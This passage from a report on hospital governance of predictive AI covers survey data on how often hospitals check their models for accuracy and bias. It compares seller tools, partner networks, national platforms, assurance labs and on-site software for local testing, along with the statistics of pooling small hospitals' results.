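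*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), adds figures for 2024. Its 2023 figures differ slightly from the university's. The last three rows of the table cover only hospitals that used models, and count a hospital only if it had checked all or most of its models. The figures by type of hospital appear to use the same standard.

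| | All, 2023 | All, 2024 | Independent, 2024 | In a larger system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 66% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| Checked accuracy | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Checked for bias | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored models after launch | Not asked | 58% | 38% | 62% |

The 2024 figures rise to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring if they include hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models.

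The gap in accuracy checks between independent hospitals and those in larger systems grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. About three quarters of the change came from the larger systems, where the rate rose from 66% to 76%. The rate at independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, but only about 170 of them used models, so the decline could be due to chance.

In 2024, 23% of independent hospitals that used predictive models had developed some themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals in larger systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build models are also more likely to test them than hospitals that depend on sellers, probably because building and testing take the same skills.

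### What the answers leave out

The surveyors asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A small hospital could truthfully answer "all" if its parent group had tested every model, but only at the main hospital. The question also didn't cover who ran the tests, how many cases they used, whether there was a pass mark or whether any model failed.

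The chief information officer typically answered the survey and may not have seen the tests. In 2024, 15% didn't know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who said it had checked none of its models. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported checking accuracy and the same share reported checking bias, perhaps because a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. About half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match the national mix of hospitals, but this can't correct for careful hospitals being more willing to reply.

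The result also depends on which hospitals are counted as users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the patient-record system. It found that 66% of hospitals had checked accuracy on most or all of their models. Only 47% had done all three kinds of check that widely, and 33% had done none of them that widely.

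Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, was far more pessimistic. He said he knew of no US health system able to do the validation that AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). He was probably thinking of a much stricter test than most hospitals were when they answered yes.

### Five sources of help

The table gives the usual arrangement for each source, although details vary between projects.

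| Source of help | Who holds the data | Who labels the cases | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The buyer, if it runs the seller's tool itself | The buyer, often from existing records | The seller, then the buyer through the price | The seller wants its product to pass |
| Larger partner | Usually the buyer | The buyer, with advice | Charities so far | The partner may compete for patients or have models of its own |
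| National or regional service | The service | Registries and past records | A central body, probably with public money | The people running it may belong to the profession the product would affect |
| Assurance lab | The lab | The lab, often from a nearby hospital's records | Seller, buyer or both | A paying seller may expect approval |
| Software on the buyer's premises | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, in staff time | The model's developer may choose the measures |

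One seller, Epic, which makes the sepsis models described earlier, released free testing software in 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*, the software runs inside a hospital's record system, collects a model's scores and the patients' later outcomes, and shows the results by age, sex and race. It also automates matching up the data, which an Epic executive says is the slowest part of a test. The software works with other companies' models too, though the first version could not test models that write text.

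Some critics think a company that sells models shouldn't supply the tool for judging them. Epic replies that the tool doesn't depend on Epic's code, and since the source code is public, anyone can check it for tricks. But the result depends on what counts as a correct answer, as the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model showed, so a hospital should choose its own definition of a correct answer before using the tool. Epic designed the tool mainly for data scientists and clinicians, and only hopes that a clinician working alone can use it.

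A larger partner can help with the testing. Gulamali and colleagues propose a "hub-and-spoke" network in which institutions with AI expertise (the hubs) help clinics and small hospitals (the spokes) choose, test and monitor products. The Health AI Partnership, a group that includes Duke Health and the Mayo Clinic, started a pilot in 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site picked a product it wanted to use. Two chose tools that write up doctors' conversations with patients, two chose products from their record-system company, and one chose an approved medical device. The hubs hold monthly teaching sessions and office hours.

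The pilot had no results to report by October 2025. Gulamali and colleagues point instead to federal centres that once helped small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted records at least in part, compared with 58% of the others. Practices that signed up were probably already keener on electronic records, and installing a record system is a different task from testing a model. Some of the paper's many authors work for Epic, for law firms, or for hospitals that could be paid to act as hubs.

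A buyer with a partner still needs local staff. The proposal asks each spoke to have a project manager, an IT team, an analytics team, a clinician who supports the project and a senior executive, although outsiders can fill some of these roles. A large medical centre can offer its computers as well as advice. Such a centre needs a system for running AI products on local images, separate from the systems that staff use for patient care, as *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) recommends.

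**A national or regional service.** The Swedish study of badly set mammography thresholds used a shared testing platform called VAI-B. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, explain why Sweden needed one. Most hospitals lack the equipment to test these products themselves, and sending images to a seller exposes private data and risks the seller training on the test cases. The platform works like this:

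1. Hospitals send their radiologists' past decisions to the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, and the national breast cancer registry sends the diagnoses.
2. The institute picks every woman with cancer, a random sample of healthy women, and everyone screened in 2017.
3. The hospitals replace the women's names with codes and upload the images to a private cloud.
4. The sellers' products, already installed there, score the images. The sellers can't see the images, and the hospitals can't see the sellers' code.
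5. The institute compares the scores with the diagnoses and with the radiologists' decisions.

In the pilot, three products scored images from three regions. Large samples cost a lot to store and process, but a service may not need all of them. Schurz and colleagues got nearly the same results from 5,201 examinations from 2017 as from all of that year's roughly 41,000. They kept all 867 examinations of women with cancer, used about five examinations of healthy women for each one, and gave the healthy women's examinations extra weight to restore the true proportions.

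The platform's main weakness is that its images are old, because the researchers wanted three years of follow-up to find missed cancers and so left out the most recent ones. They also had enough images from only two makers of mammography machines. A clinic with a new Siemens machine would learn something about how the products compare, but not where to set its threshold. The platform's leaders also lead the Swedish Society of Breast Radiology, which should help hospitals trust the results, but radiologists have a stake in whether AI takes over some of their reading.

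An assurance lab could test the model for the buyer. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US network of labs that would test health AI to common standards. Shah, Halamka and Saria sit on the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group that has promoted the idea. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* says the labs would also serve rural clinics and community hospitals that can't test models themselves.

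About 80 people from member organisations discussed the plan in October 2024 but couldn't agree on who should pay when a hospital wants a product tested before buying it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. A seller that pays may expect a pass and can add the cost to its price. If hospitals pay, those that most need help are the least able to afford it. One doctor suggested splitting the cost. Some hospitals and companies also worried about sharing trade secrets with a lab run by a competitor.

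The labs may have no oversight, either. In Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*, an FDA director says the agency has no authority to regulate them. A buyer considering a lab should therefore ask who funds it and whether it publishes failures.

**Software on the buyer's premises.** *FAIVOR* (Slob, Akhmad and colleagues, 2025) presents a "push-button" tool from the Netherlands. The developer of a model packs it into a container, a bundle of everything the model needs to run, and publishes a description of the required inputs. The hospital downloads the container and runs it on site, so no patient data leaves the building. It loads a table of its own patients and selects the measures it wants, such as positive predictive value. The tool also summarises the patients' characteristics, so the hospital can compare them with those of the patients the model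 was built on.

Someone still has to build that table, with the right columns, units and outcomes, and this is much of the work. FAIVOR can't yet test models that read images. The seller must also supply the model in a container, which companies that guard their software may refuse to do. In the published demonstration, the developers of a model that predicts how rectal cancer responds to treatment used FAIVOR to test their own model. This shows that the software runs, but not that a hospital without an analyst could use it.

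### Local failures that testers have caught

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British breast-screening programme in which the model would have recalled 48.3% of women at the seller's preset threshold. Setting the threshold on local images cut this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. Anyone could have spotted both problems by counting how many women the model flagged, but fixing them required local cases and a seller willing to change the threshold.

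Sellers can also help find faults in their own products, as Google's researchers did in the London silent run, but a buyer can't count on every seller to publish the result.

Using the Swedish platform, researchers found that products performed differently in two regions with the same make of machine. Their study used old images, so it shows that a shared service can detect a local difference, but not that one has stopped a bad purchase. Outside health care, the National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the British police's photo-search tool, but only after police had begun using it.

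The evidence for the other sources is weaker. The hub-and-spoke pilot was still under evaluation in late 2025, and FAIVOR's demonstration reported no failure. Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works* describes how staff at UMass Chan Medical School's assurance lab assembled millions of heart tracings to test a tool that predicts heart complications in pregnancy. They also check whether clinicians understand a tool's output. The article does not show that the lab's testing has caught a failure.

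### Central or local testing

Supporters of central testing say hospitals waste money when each one tests the same product. One participant in the October 2024 discussion guessed that US health systems together spend hundreds of millions of dollars on evaluating a technology, yet each gets only as good a test as it can afford alone. A central lab could test rival products on the same cases and publish the results. It could also collect enough positive cases to measure sensitivity properly, which few small hospitals can do.

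Others think a central test measures the wrong thing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that a model has to be evaluated in the setting where staff will use it, because differences between the test population and the real one cause most prediction failures in health care. Califf took the same view. The coalition responded by giving each lab data from its own part of the country, so that a hospital could choose a lab with similar patients. UMass Chan's lab, for example, often uses records from hospitals in central Massachusetts.

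A lab whose patients resemble the buyer's can still miss a local failure, because its machines may differ from the buyer's in model and software version. The two Swedish regions had similar patients, but their machines probably differed in this way. No central lab could have predicted the problem that followed the British programme's upgrade, because the upgrade happened after the threshold was set.

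The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Applied Clinical Trials (2024) reports that Shah and colleagues themselves list local labs, and sellers that equip hospitals to run their own tests, as alternatives to a national network. It is harder to agree on what to require of small hospitals. Gulamali and colleagues fear that if regulators require local tests before they fund any help, poorer hospitals will have to give up AI. But many hospitals already use models they haven't tested, so waiting for help also puts patients at risk. Regulators could start by requiring checks of flag rates and missing scores, which any hospital can count. These checks would cost little and could have revealed the British failure.

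British health workers interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* also questioned whether every site could keep up the testing, and warned that clinicians may not want to be "gatekeepers" without specialist training. They suggested giving the job to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to a central body. They also proposed sending staff from small organisations to work on tests at larger ones.

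### Experts write the test and the site supplies the cases

Medical laboratories in the United States already divide the work this way. According to the College of American Pathologists' *CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI*, the FDA reviews a test before sale, and each laboratory then checks the test's performance on site before using it. Laboratories also repeat certain calibration checks every six months. AI is harder to check this way because a laboratory can buy samples with a known concentration of glucose, but it can't buy an equivalent reference sample for the patients a sepsis model will assess next month.

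A group of experts could write one protocol for an AI product, with the definition of a positive case, the sampling rule, the measures and a ready-made spreadsheet. Each site would label its own cases, run the product and send back only the four counts from the table in the first section, so no patient's record would leave the site.

Suppose ten small hospitals each have 12 positive cases. If the model catches 10 of the 12 at one hospital, that hospital can conclude only that sensitivity is between 52% and 98%. Together the hospitals have 120 positive cases. If the model catches 96 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an interval from about 72% to 87%.

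The shared protocol can also reveal a problem at one hospital. Suppose the model caught only 5 of 12 positives at one site. If its sensitivity were 80% everywhere, a given hospital would get a result at least this bad about 0.4% of the time, and at least one of the ten hospitals would get one about 4% of the time. The affected hospital has good reason to check its data feed and label more cases. The experts would have to report each hospital's counts separately, because the problem would not show in the pooled sensitivity of 80%.

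This arrangement catches only large differences, since 12 positive cases are too few to distinguish 80% sensitivity from 65%. It also fails if sites interpret the protocol differently or send their tidiest cases. The experts should first try the protocol at two or three sites and rewrite any instruction that staff interpret differently. Cities that buy the same product, or firms in the same trade, could also pool their counts if they use the same version and settings.

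### The tasks that stay with the buyer

An outside statistician can calculate how many cases a test needs, but usually doesn't know what is typical at the site. Local staff know, for example, that one clinic still uses an older scanner, that referrals from the prison arrive on paper, or that the machines will get new software in March. They should list every device, location and route by which cases arrive, and check that the sample includes cases from each. The statistician can then decide how many cases to draw from each group.

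Interpreting the labels also takes local knowledge. When Cossío and colleagues collected about 1.3 million screening records from the three Swedish regions, 11.6% had no decision by a radiologist. Many of those women had been invited but never came. An outsider who treated a blank as "healthy" would have counted women nobody had examined. The exports also arrived in non-standard formats with only brief descriptions of the columns. Before anyone calculates a result, the buyer's staff can settle such questions by reading 20 or 30 records with whoever runs the analysis.

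Expert testers can't decide how much error is acceptable either. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a pilot of central testing on mammograms from 26,000 women at two British screening centres, plus 2,054 extra positive cases. The tool and the human readers detected different cancers. The test results couldn't settle how much difference between the tool's sensitivity and specificity and the readers' was acceptable, so the researchers recommended that somebody set those limits.

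Suppose a test shows that, among 10,000 women, one threshold would find 46 cancers and recall 1,000 women, while a higher one would find 43 and recall 600. A statistician can estimate the uncertainty in each number. Whether finding three more cancers justifies recalling 400 more women depends on how many appointments the clinic has, how long the women would wait and how much harm a late diagnosis does. The clinic is responsible for that choice, so its own staff should make it, preferably after asking some of the women they screen.

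They should also agree on who has the final say. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive models said several people or groups were accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four people or groups. Several reviewers may catch more mistakes, but each may assume another has checked the model. A small buyer can avoid this by naming one person, such as the head of radiology or the finance manager, who approves the pass mark before the test and has the authority to refuse the product afterwards.
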